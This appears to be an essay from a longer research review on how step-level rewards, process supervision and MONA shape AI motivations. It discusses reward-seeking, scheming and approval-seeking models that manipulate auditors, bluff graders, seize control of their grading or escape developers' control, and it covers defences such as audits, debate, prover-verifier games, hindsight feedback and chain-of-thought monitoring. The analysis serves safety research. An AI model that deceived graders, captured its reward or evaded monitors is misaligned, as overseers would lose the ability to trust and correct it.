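Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, make this argument for training in general. They define a motivation as a tendency to choose actions that the model believes will lead to a certain result, and use the term to predict behaviour, not to describe the network's internal workings. In their account, training strengthens whatever motivations lead to highly rewarded behaviour. A collection of narrow motivations can earn as much reward as a general desire for reward, but it does worse in each new environment until training adds a motivation for it. A general desire for reward helps in every environment, so training reinforces it more often. Similarly, they say, language models learn general patterns as well as memorising particular texts because the patterns help them predict many texts.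 But they consider it highly plausible that developers use only a few types of reward, in which case one narrow motivation for each type would be enough.

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) disputes the stronger claim that agents trained by reinforcement learning will come to value reward above all else. He argues that reward strengthens the computations that led to it. If an agent earns reward for putting rubbish in a bin, training strengthens its tendency to recognise rubbish and pick it up. It strengthens thoughts about reward only if the agent was already having them. Training that selects for reward selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward, such as a clean floor. Turner also points out that humans don't care mainly about reproductive success, even though evolution selected them for it.

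This is a good reason not to infer reward-seeking from high scores, but it is less reassuring about language models. Turner acknowledged in the essay that he had not analysed models that learn from text before reinforcement learning. Such models have already read about graders, tests and rewards, so they may have thoughts about graders that training could strengthen. He has since accepted this point and now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022. He also granted that varied training could reinforce thoughts about reward across many tasks while reinforcing each narrower skill on only a few, which is close to Mallen and Shlegeris's argument.

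Turner later limited his claim to policy-gradient methods, which developers often use for language models. *When is reward ever the optimization target* cites an objection from the writer Gwern Branwen, who argued that a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms do make reward the target. Reward-seeking in o3's late checkpoints supports the view that a general tendency can develop, since it extended to invented preferences that the checkpoints had learned only from documents. But OpenAI has not said that it used step rewards for o3, so this result doesn't show that a step grader would have the same effect.

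### The exchange between Byrnes and Karnofsky

In 2023 the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes and Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, discussed whether process supervision would prevent dangerous planning. Byrnes at first misunderstood Karnofsky's version of the idea, and they resolved the misunderstanding in a 7,000-word comment thread. Byrnes's essay *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA* explains their conclusions.

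In Karnofsky's version, the AI thinks without access to the outside world and then proposes a step. Usually the step goes ahead, but sometimes auditors stop the AI first and judge the proposal. Their judgement updates only the thinking that led to that proposal. For example, the AI might brainstorm for five hours where nobody can see and then propose sending an email, and the auditors would judge only the email. MONA later developed much the same idea.

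Byrnes thought that calling this "process-based" was "almost a shell game". Each proposal is the outcome of hidden thinking, even though a list of proposals looks like a process. The auditors' score for the email is a step reward for the whole project, but it works like an outcome reward for the five hours of brainstorming.

Byrnes nevertheless agreed that the method solves the problem Karnofsky had in mind. Suppose an AI sometimes gains a little money or influence improperly, nobody notices, and its results improve. Outcome rewards reinforce this behaviour, and the AI may become bolder and more skilful at it over time. Karnofsky's version prevents this because no reward depends on what happened in the outside world. Byrnes also thought ordinary computer security could deal with the risk that the AI might break out of its isolation slightly, by accident, and earn reward for doing so.

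Byrnes then said that the method trains the AI both to make proposals look better than they are and to manipulate the auditors. He expected the AI to attach explanations to its proposals, and he expected these explanations to turn gradually into subtle manipulation or even disinformation when auditors can't check the facts. Karnofsky replied that making a proposal look better than it is isn't the kind of dangerous behaviour that leads to AI escaping human control. Byrnes tentatively agreed, because manipulating auditors into giving a high score seemed to him much less bad than manipulating them into helping the AI escape.

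They disagreed about what the AI would learn during the hidden thinking. The AI is more likely to produce a high-scoring email if it sets itself subgoals, plans ahead, invents new strategies, notices what it doesn't understand, and works out in detail how the audit would go for each email it might write. The reward for the final proposal reinforces all of this thinking, even if a human couldn't make sense of it. Byrnes described modelling the audit as a fairly benign kind of manipulation, but he worried that the skill would carry over to other kinds. An AI with all of these abilities would have most of what it needs to use a proposal as the first step in a plan against its developers.

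The AI would also need a reason to carry out such a plan, and Byrnes thought training would probably give it one. Auditors judge a proposal partly by predicting its consequences, so an AI that predicts the consequences will be better at predicting the auditors. Its expectations about the future will then correlate with its rewards, and he expected this to give it some desires about the future as well.

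One objection is that myopic training would remove an AI's desire for good results, because it discourages the AI from giving up approval now to gain something later. Byrnes conceded that training would correct this behaviour whenever it appeared. But under normal conditions, an AI that wants good results will tend to pass its next audit, so training strengthens the desire. Approval and results might conflict only in an unfamiliar situation, such as a real opportunity to escape, and a capable AI might succeed on its first attempt.

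Karnofsky accepted that an AI could still learn the wrong goals and plan to achieve them. In a passage that Byrnes quotes, he judged this "noticeably less likely" under process supervision than the problems caused by rewarding unintended outcomes, and he took seriously the possibility that it would not become a problem. Byrnes thought this optimism depends on how the AI acquires its abilities. If it learned almost everything by imitating human writing, it would probably plan only in typically human ways and for typically human ends, which do not include overthrowing humanity. That protection would be weaker if the AI did long periods of hidden thinking and was rewarded for whatever worked.

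Byrnes seems right that step rewards encourage useful hidden thinking, including thinking about the grader, although outcome rewards do this too. His argument about desires is weaker, because an AI needs beliefs about the future to predict an auditor's forecast but doesn't have to care whether the forecast comes true. He assumed an AI that learns a model of the world and learns to assign values to the situations it predicts, and he warned that his conclusions might not apply to language models.

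The auditors' mistakes also count against Byrnes's argument. Suppose auditors approve a proposal exactly when it would help, except for predictable mistakes in 5% of cases. An AI that wants real results will sometimes lose approval because of those mistakes, while an AI that predicts the auditors can allow for them. Training should therefore favour approval-seeking over a concern for results, just as labelling mistakes favour the human simulator. But this pressure comes only from the cases where the auditors are wrong, so it weakens as they improve, which partly supports Byrnes.

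Mallen and Shlegeris describe a realistic case of this kind. A company that wants its AI to advance AI research over many years can't delay rewards until the results are known, so it might reward work that its staff judge to be progress. An AI that wants the company's research to advance would score well, because the company designed the reward to track that goal. Each reward would depend only on a judgement made at the time, yet the AI could still develop a long-term goal.

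Byrnes's concern depends on how much thinking the AI does in each step. He worried more about an AI that thinks for an hour with a large scratchpad and a saved copy of the internet than about a single pass through GPT-4. He was not concerned about treacherous plans if the AI could do only a little hidden thinking per step, but he doubted that such an AI could do much useful work. His argument therefore applies more strongly to an agent that reasons privately for hours before each graded action than to a model whose grader scores every line of a mathematical solution.

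Byrnes felt more strongly about the method's limitations than about the danger. He compared a myopically trained AI to an employee who believes that the world will end just before he presses Send, and that his boss will then judge whether the email looked like a good idea. Such an employee has no interest in the reply, so he never asks a question in order to get the answer.

In one of Byrnes's examples, an AI that is designing an aircraft proposes asking a supplier how it tempers its bolts. The question may be exactly what the project needs, but an auditor who hasn't followed the project couldn't distinguish it from a thousand similar ones. In another, the AI asks to buy a laser safety standard for $225 because it is unsure about a rule, and the auditor can't tell whether it is really unsure. Byrnes doubted that an AI trained in this way could achieve anything significant, though he also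 worried that he had overlooked good counter-arguments. MONA's two-step tasks could not test his objection, because they involved little context that a grader could miss.

### Approval for its own sake or as a means

Byrnes and Karnofsky agreed that the AI would try to win approval, but still disagreed about whether it would also want something beyond that. Carlsmith, in *Scheming AIs* (2023), calls training gaming terminal if the model values reward for its own sake and instrumental if it values reward for what it leads to. Ajeya Cotra draws a similar distinction between "sycophants" and "schemers", which Redwood Research cites.

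An AI can game training for instrumental reasons without scheming. In Carlsmith's example, an AI seeks high reward because it wants the people who designed it to get raises. A schemer usually has goals that extend beyond the current training episode. It cooperates with training for now because it expects that scoring badly would mean less power later for AIs with its goals.

Step rewards affect these motives differently. If the bridge agent wants fewer recorded closures, it will propose whatever reduces them and lose reward whenever the engineer dislikes its methods, so step approval selects against this motive. A competent schemer proposes whatever the engineer likes and loses no reward. Mallen and Shlegeris conclude that, in their model, process supervision does not change how strongly training selects for schemers.

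Schemers are then no less likely than before, though that doesn't make them likely. Mallen and Shlegeris mention that there are far more possible long-term goals than ways of wanting reward for its own sake, and almost any long-term goal could lead to scheming. But a schemer has to keep working out that reward serves its distant goal, and training may favour a model that skips this reasoning. During training, a schemer may also never need to do anything except earn reward. The parts of the network that represent its other goals could then degrade, leaving a model that simply wants reward. The first of these arguments makes schemers seem more likely and the other two make them seem less likely, but we don't know how strong each effect would be in a real network.

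Step rewards might still make a difference among models that value reward for its own sake. Redwood Research argues that MONA favours a model that cares only about the score of its current action over one that cares about its reward for the whole episode. The narrower motive would probably be safer, since an AI could hardly take control of anything with one action and would have less reason to coordinate its actions across steps. It might coordinate them anyway, because if a few of its actions gained control of the grading, it could easily give high scores to the earlier actions that had helped. Redwood Research also cautions that MONA could instead produce a model driven by a collection of habits.

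### When the grader is absent, mistaken or open to capture

*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* emphasises that models with different motives can behave almost identically in training and then act very differently in use. The table compares three simplified versions of the bridge agent. The approval-seeker wants a high score for its current proposal, the outcome-seeker wants fewer recorded closures, and the schemer wants control of the town's budget.

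| Situation | Approval-seeker | Outcome-seeker | Schemer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody is grading | May behave as if someone were, or follow other motives | Reduces recorded closures, even by means the engineer would reject | Behaves well if it suspects a test, but may otherwise try to gain control |
| The engineer over-rates a weak repair | Proposes the repair | Proposes it only if it will reduce recorded closures | Usually proposes it, to keep the engineer's trust |
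| The agent can take over the engineer's scoring account | Does so if this will raise its current score | Does so if the engineer is blocking a plan it prefers | Waits until it expects to get away with it |

The approval-seeker's behaviour is hardest to predict when nobody is grading. Redwood Research considers two possibilities. The agent might always act on the chance that it is in training, however small, because an agent that relaxed whenever it thought it was unobserved would sometimes be wrong and lose reward. Or it might care less about approval as grading becomes less likely, so its other motives would have more influence. A slightly virtuous agent might then do better work than it did under supervision, while an agent with some desire for long-term power would become more dangerous.

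An approval-seeker has no reason to point out the grader's mistakes. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (May 2026) treats this as one of the main near-term dangers. "Fitness-seekers" is its term for models that want reward, approval, deployment or something closely related. They try to do well only in ways that someone might check, so their work may look thorough without being sound. According to the essay, this is likely to harm safety research more than research on making AI more capable, because poor safety work is harder to recognise than poor capabilities work, which performance tests can expose.

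An approval-seeker is also relatively easy to correct. If the town finds that the engineer has been overrating weak repairs, it can announce better criteria, and the agent will want to meet them as long as it believes the announcement. An outcome-seeker would welcome the new criteria only if they led to fewer recorded closures.

An approval-seeker is much less safe if someone can take control of its grader. Developers can usually satisfy it easily by giving it good scores, but so can anyone else who gains control of the scores. A rival company, a criminal or another AI might use good scores to persuade it to cause harm. Redwood Research expects sufficiently capable fitness-seekers to take control themselves once that becomes the most reliable way to get the rewards they want. An approval-seeker can become dangerous without a long-term goal if it has enough power to make seizing the grading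 process easier than doing the work.

Motives could also change after deployment. The same essay describes how one copy of a model might adopt a long-term goal, perhaps because someone gives it an unusually ambitious task, and then pass the goal to other copies through shared memory. Developers who had trained an approval-seeker would then eventually face something closer to a schemer.

### Can developers tell the motives apart?

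Developers can expose an approval-seeker with what Redwood Research calls an honest test. They give a model genuine control over its own training in an isolated setting and watch whether it sets its reward to the maximum. A model that cares only about its current reward should do so, even if it knows the developers will then not deploy it. A schemer would probably refuse, because it needs to be deployed. But a model may not believe the offer, and training it to behave better in such tests could just teach it to distrust them.

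Developers can also have experts examine a sample of the work without using their verdicts in training. For the bridge agent, independent engineers could inspect some of the repairs that its usual grader approved. They might catch an approval-seeker that exploits the grader's mistakes or an outcome-seeker that manipulates the record of closures. But a schemer may exploit the same mistakes to avoid losing reward, so the inspection can reveal a problem without identifying the motive behind it.

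A third method is to ask one copy of a model to check another copy's work. An approval-seeker, which wants only its own reward, should report misconduct if accurate reports earn a good score. A schemer has a reason to protect another copy that shares its goals. The difference disappears when the misconduct is too subtle for anyone to confirm the report, because the approval-seeker would then expect no reward for reporting it.

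Researchers can also look for knowledge that a model doesn't reveal. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from “Quirky” Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Simple classifiers applied to the models' internal activity could usually still recover the correct answer. This is encouraging for cases where a model knows that a step is wrong but expects the grader to accept it. But the researchers had created these errors deliberately and tied them to an obvious cue, whereas the probe that Wen and colleagues tried on a model trained by RLHF did little better than chance. Even a reliable classifier would show only that the model knew the step was wrong, which is true of both an approval-seeker and a schemer.

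Schemers are the hardest to detect because they have a reason to pass every test that affects their deployment. An approval-seeker that cares only about the current score has no such reason, and Redwood Research expects developers to notice signs of misalignment in most such models before they become dangerous. The greater risk is that developers respond by repeatedly retraining or discarding models that fail, which may eventually produce either a model with better motives or one that has learned to hide its motives more carefully.

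## What brings pleasing the grader closer to reasoning well?

Developers can't yet tell reliably why a model pleases its grader, but they can try to make good reasoning the easiest way to do it. Training also rewards steps that the grader overrates, so some remedies target the grader's errors. Better-informed graders make smaller errors, and training models to produce checkable solutions makes the remaining errors harder to exploit. Developers can also leave private reasoning ungraded, or accept that a model will exploit some errors and limit what it learns from doing so. The main experiments on these remedies did not use step rewards, so applying their results to step graders is an extrapolation.

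### Smaller steps and careful audits

Developers decide how much a model does before a grader scores it. In a post about MONA, Farquhar and colleagues recommend steps small enough that none can affect the world much.

But a step can be too small to judge. A commenter on the post asked how MONA would work for an agent that operates a computer, and predicted that training would produce actions that look good to the grader but accomplish nothing. Rohin Shah, who co-wrote the post, replied that each step should cover perhaps a hundred actions the size of a button click. A grader who sees only one click may not know its purpose, like Byrnes's auditor who had to judge a question about bolts. Showing the grader a hundred clicks makes the purpose easier to follow, but leaves more to check.

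Shah expected a weak agent trained this way to be inefficient, but not useless. Suppose the agent is booking a restaurant table, and an inattentive grader approves a click on the menu. The grader can see what has happened so far, so it should approve going back and then the booking link. The agent can recover from random lapses this way, but if a grader makes the same mistake every time, training will reinforce the action that exploits it.

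Shah also suggested showing the grader the screen that appears immediately after each action, which would prevent many simple errors. This relaxes MONA's rule slightly, because the agent gains an incentive to control what appears on that screen, though not on any later one.

Developers can also examine steps more carefully. Farquhar and colleagues would allow a grader to spend thousands of hours researching an action's likely consequences, as long as it never checks what the action actually led to. Nobody could do this for every step, but occasional audits may be enough if the penalty for failing one is large.

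Take the invented grader that passes 95% of valid steps, 30% of plausible invalid steps and 5% of visible failures. Suppose developers send a random 5% of steps to auditors instead, who pass only 5% of plausible invalid steps. The model loses 5 points if the auditors reject a step that it presented as sound. A bluff then scores, on average,

$$0.95\times0.30+0.05\,(0.05\times1-0.95\times5)=0.05$$

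Audits reduce the score for bluffing from 0.30 to no more than the score for failing visibly. But auditors will wrongly reject some sound steps, and penalizing those steps may discourage correct ideas that are hard to defend. The audits also have to be unpredictable, because a model that could tell which steps the auditors would see could bluff on the others. Some models already reason about who might be watching, although none of them is known to have been trained on step rewards.

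### Explanations and critics

An agent often knows something its grader doesn't, so Farquhar and colleagues also let approval depend on the agent's explanation of why a step is valuable. For example, an agent that asks to buy a safety standard can quote the rule it is unsure about. But the explanation is part of the step, so training also rewards an invented statistic if it persuades the grader.

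Whether explanations help therefore depends on whether the grader can check them. If fluent explanations raise the invented grader's pass rate for plausible invalid steps from 30% to 40%, bluffing beats an honest attempt whenever the model's chance of finding a valid step is below about 39%, rather than 28%. If the grader instead requires a calculation that it can rerun, the pass rate should fall, and bluffing will beat an honest attempt in fewer cases.

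Other models can help by criticising the step. Another commenter on the MONA post sketched how this could work for a model that reasons at length. A rater sees a problem, an intended solution, the reasoning so far and two candidate next steps, and two debaters argue over which step is better. One debater might point out that a step only rephrases a sentence from 50,000 tokens earlier, or that a step with no obvious purpose may contain a hidden message. A judge model learns to imitate the rater, and developers use its scores to train the grader that supplies approval.

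The rater in this scheme prefers several sensible steps over one leap they can't follow, even if the leap is correct. This keeps the reasoning checkable but loses some good ideas. The debaters also learn to convince the judge, so they face the same pressure to persuade as the model they criticise. The scheme works only if a debater finds it easier to expose a flaw than to hide one.

Experiments on debate, several of which are reviewed in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024), have had mixed results. Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that debate did not make human judges more accurate when their time was limited. Michael and colleagues (2023) found that human judges did better with debate than with a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time. Khan and colleagues (2024) found that models trained only to persuade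 could still help non-expert judges. These experiments mainly used questions about a fictional story, and debaters could support their claims with verified quotations from it. A step in a business plan or a proof may not include anything as easy to verify.

### Prover-verifier games

Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tried to train a model to write solutions that a much weaker grader can check. They used a prover-verifier game, in which a large model, the prover, writes solutions and a small model, the verifier, scores how likely each one is to be correct. They instruct the prover either to write correct solutions that convince the verifier (the helpful role) or to write incorrect ones that do (the sneaky role).

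In each round of the game, the researchers train a new verifier to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using examples from the original prover and the provers of earlier rounds. They then train the prover against that verifier. To calculate the reward, they subtract the average score of the prover's attempts at the same problem in the same role from each attempt's score. The example below uses invented scores to show how the rewards depend on the result, $V'$.

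| Solution | $V'$ | Reward if helpful | Reward if sneaky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing and correct | 0.8 | 0.8 | −0.8 |
| Convincing but incorrect | 0.8 | −0.8 | 0.8 |
| Unconvincing | −0.3 | −1 | −1 |

The helpful prover loses reward when it convinces the verifier of something false, so the verifier's approval benefits it only when the solution is right. The sneaky prover finds the verifier's weaknesses, and its solutions become training examples for the next verifier. In an idealised version of the game, Kirchner and colleagues prove that the players are in equilibrium exactly when the helpful prover writes only correct solutions and the verifier accepts all of them and rejects every incorrect solution. Real networks don't meet the proof's assumptions, and training isn't guaranteed to reach this equilibrium.

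The researchers used grade-school mathematics and models from the GPT-4 family. For comparison, they trained one prover solely to get the right answer. It became very accurate, but it began solving each problem in several ways, and its solutions eventually became largely unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to judge a solution became slower and less accurate as this training went on. The helpful prover also became more accurate than the original model, and its solutions stayed as easy to judge. But it was less accurate than the prover trained only on answers, and the researchers call this loss of accuracy a legibility tax.

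The verifiers also became harder to fool, which the researchers tested by training separate sneaky provers to attack them. When the verifier had a hundredth of the prover's computing power, no attack after the first round succeeded within 8,000 training steps. Verifiers a tenth of that size remained exploitable for several more rounds. The sneaky prover's mistakes became subtler, and people caught fewer of them, although this result comes from a pilot study with design flaws. When GPT-4 scored short portions of these solutions, the average score rose over the rounds but the lowest stayed very low. The mistakes were confined to a small part of each solution, where a capable step grader could still find them.

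A verifier as large as the prover worked less well. It did not become more robust in later rounds, and the provers trained against it were accurate but hard to check. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a sneaky prover can simulate the mistakes of a verifier that closely resembles it, though they may also have chosen poor training settings. If the first explanation is right, developers should be wary of using a copy of a model to grade that model's steps.

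In another version, the prover was not assigned a role and earned reward only for convincing the verifier, as in ordinary training for approval. The researchers trained it until fewer than 20% of its answers were correct, added its solutions to the verifier's training data and repeated the process. The verifiers generally became harder to exploit. The solutions did not become significantly easier or harder for people to judge, but this comparison also comes from a flawed pilot study.

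The successful version therefore needs known answers during training as well as approval, and such answers are not available for most plans and research proposals. Kirchner and colleagues hope that a prover trained on varied problems with known answers would also write checkable solutions to other problems, but they used only one set of problems and could not test this. They also rewarded whole solutions, not separate steps.

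### Feedback after simulated consequences

A rater can also judge better after seeing what a piece of advice leads to. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, begin with the observation that an assistant's words can change the forecast on which its rating depends. Let $z$ be a customer's state of mind after talking to the assistant, $s$ the state of the world, and $EU(s,z)$ how well things will turn out for the customer on average. An immediate rating reflects the foresight value, while a rating based on consequences reflects the hindsight value:

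$$V_{\text{foresight}}=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim b(z)}[EU(s,z)]\qquad V_{\text{hindsight}}=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim P}[EU(s,z)]$$

The first average uses the customer's beliefs, $b(z)$, which the assistant can influence. The second uses probabilities from a separate model of the world, $P$, which need not take the conversation as input.

Suppose a customer wants a television with 8K resolution, and the shop has none. Buying a suitable television is worth 1, buying an unsuitable one −1 and buying nothing 0. If the assistant claims that one model has 8K and the customer is 95% convinced, the foresight value is $0.95-0.05=0.9$, but the hindsight value is −1. An honest answer leads to no purchase, which is worth 0, so lying earns a higher immediate rating than honesty but a lower hindsight rating.

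Liang and colleagues trained small Llama models to advise simulated customers. A larger Llama model played the customers, simulated what happened after they decided and supplied the ratings. Under immediate ratings, satisfaction rose during training while the advice became less useful. Hindsight ratings largely prevented this. The researchers then had 200 people use two of the trained assistants for shopping. They rated the service from 1 to 5, before and after buyers learned whether their purchase met the requirement.

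| Assistant trained on | Rating before | Rating after | Actual benefit (1 is best) | Buyers' regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Hindsight ratings | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

This is strong evidence that hindsight ratings can stop an assistant from learning to make false promises. The evidence on sycophancy is weaker. On a separate test, the sycophancy score was 0.685 for the original model, 0.700 after training on immediate ratings and 0.667 after training on hindsight ratings. The shopping experiment was also easy to simulate, because the researchers had a table of every product's true features. A simulator for a research project would have to forecast results that nobody knows.

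Hindsight feedback conflicts with MONA's rule that approval must not depend on outcomes. Liang and colleagues keep the simulator's model of the world independent of what the assistant says, but the assistant's advice still affects the customer's decision, and through it the outcome. This is desirable in shopping, because the assistant gets credit for a good purchase. In a longer task, the same dependence could reward a multi-step hack. Suppose the charity's agent writes a plan with easy targets, and a simulation of the month's work shows that the agent met them all. A rater who sees this result may score the easy plan above the honest one.

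Hindsight helps a rater who would otherwise believe a false promise, while MONA helps one who would be impressed by a good result without understanding how the agent got it. A possible compromise is to use simulated outcomes only to lower a score the rater has already given. The easy plan would then gain nothing from meeting its targets, and the lie about the television would still lose approval. This idea is untested, and an agent would still have a reason to hide bad outcomes from the simulator.

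Neither method protects a user whose preferences the assistant changes. If the assistant talks the customer out of wanting 8K, the customer may be satisfied both before and after the purchase. Liang and colleagues fixed each customer's requirements in advance, so their assistants could not change them.

### Leaving private reasoning ungraded

In 2023 Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI recommended rewarding the reasoning itself, but OpenAI's practice has since moved in the other direction. In September 2026 it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which gives initial guidelines for reinforcement learning. The guidelines say that automated graders should not see a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers or acts, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*. The aim is to stop models from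 learning to evade monitors that read this reasoning. Grading reasoning for its appearance can hide misbehaviour without stopping it, according to OpenAI research that the blogger Zvi quotes in *The Most Forbidden Technique*.

This practice rules out a process reward model that scores each line of a model's private reasoning. It still allows step rewards for actions, or for work the model presents to others. One proposal combines such rewards with MONA. The model reasons privately before each step, and may think about how to win approval. It then presents the step, and the grader scores only that. Myopic training removes the reward for multi-step hacks, while a separate monitor reads the private reasoning for signs that the model is exploiting the grader within a single step.

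Leaving reasoning ungraded gives a model more room to think about its grader, which was Byrnes's worry about hours of hidden thinking. But if grading the reasoning only taught the model to stop writing about the grader, developers could no longer notice when it was thinking about it. Leaving the reasoning ungraded seems better as long as someone reads it and it includes most of the model's thinking about the grader. It may leave some out. Checkpoints from o3's capabilities training sometimes tried to satisfy the grader without having written about it, although o3 is not known to have been trained on step rewards.

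Developers also have to be careful not to turn the monitor into a grader of private reasoning, which happens if they lower the reward whenever it detects a plan to flatter the grader in the model's reasoning. They could instead use each discovery to find and repair faults in the step grader, then continue training without penalising the thought that revealed them.

Kirchner and colleagues suggest another way to separate thinking from presentation. Developers could train one model to reach the right answer by whatever reasoning works, and a second to turn that reasoning into a proof people can check. This might also avoid some of the legibility tax. The approach suits mathematics, where a proof's validity doesn't depend on how the first model reached the answer. It suits business advice less well, because a convincing case for a plan may leave out the real reason the model chose it.

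Keeping graders away from private reasoning has proved difficult. In May 2026, OpenAI reported in *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* that some graders had read the chains of thought of recent models. OpenAI found no clear sign that the models' reasoning had become less useful for monitoring, but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research mostly agrees with this analysis in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a similar error at Anthropic exposed about 8% of Claude Mythos's chains of thought to the reward function. The same error affected two earlier models and went unnoticed for a long time.

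These accidents don't show what deliberate step grading would do, because a grader that can read the reasoning doesn't necessarily reward each step. OpenAI now tests how well monitors can detect problems from a model's reasoning and actions, both during training and before deployment, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting leaves the grader's mistakes in place and is meant to change what a model learns from exploiting them. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) add to the training data an instruction that asks for an unwanted trait, then remove the instruction when they use the model. In one experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on Spanish answers in capital letters. When every training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but still often used capitals.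 Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the Spanish unsurprising, so training changes the model's general behavior less.

They also studied emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to behave badly in unrelated situations. One of their datasets contained reward hacking and another contained insecure code. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples greatly reduced the wider misalignment. In a separate test on insecure code, instructions that did not describe the bad behaviour did not reduce it.

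If a step grader over-rates confident claims, the instruction might be "This grader rewards confidence, so write whatever it will approve". The model would still earn undeserved approval during training, but it might associate the exploit with the instruction and not become more inclined to please graders elsewhere. This would be useful because that inclination can spread, as it did when training Redwood's version of gpt-oss-120b to edit tests also made it more sensitive to graders' preferences about unrelated matters.

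However, Tan and colleagues trained their models to imitate fixed responses. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, so an instruction that invites exploits would probably produce more of them. An instruction that describes the grader's weaknesses could also encourage the modelling of the grader that developers want to avoid.

The models trained on insecure code also still wrote it without the instruction, perhaps because the instruction described malice in general and not bad code. Other prompts could also bring back the wider misalignment. "You write insecure code" still led to misaligned answers on other subjects, although it had not appeared in training and contained no request for such answers, and the researchers could not explain why. A model inoculated against approval-seeking might return to it when a prompt mentions a grader.

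Developers also need to describe the trait well. Tan and colleagues trained a model on 6,000 examples each of insecure and secure code, with a trigger phrase only in the prompts for the insecure code. An instruction that mentioned only malice gave little protection against the trigger. One that said the model was malicious when the prompt contained "an unusual token" worked well, even though it did not identify the phrase. Approval-seeking may also depend on context, such as who the model thinks is grading. An instruction would probably have to describe that dependence, so developers would need to know something about how their model seeks approval before they could inoculate it.
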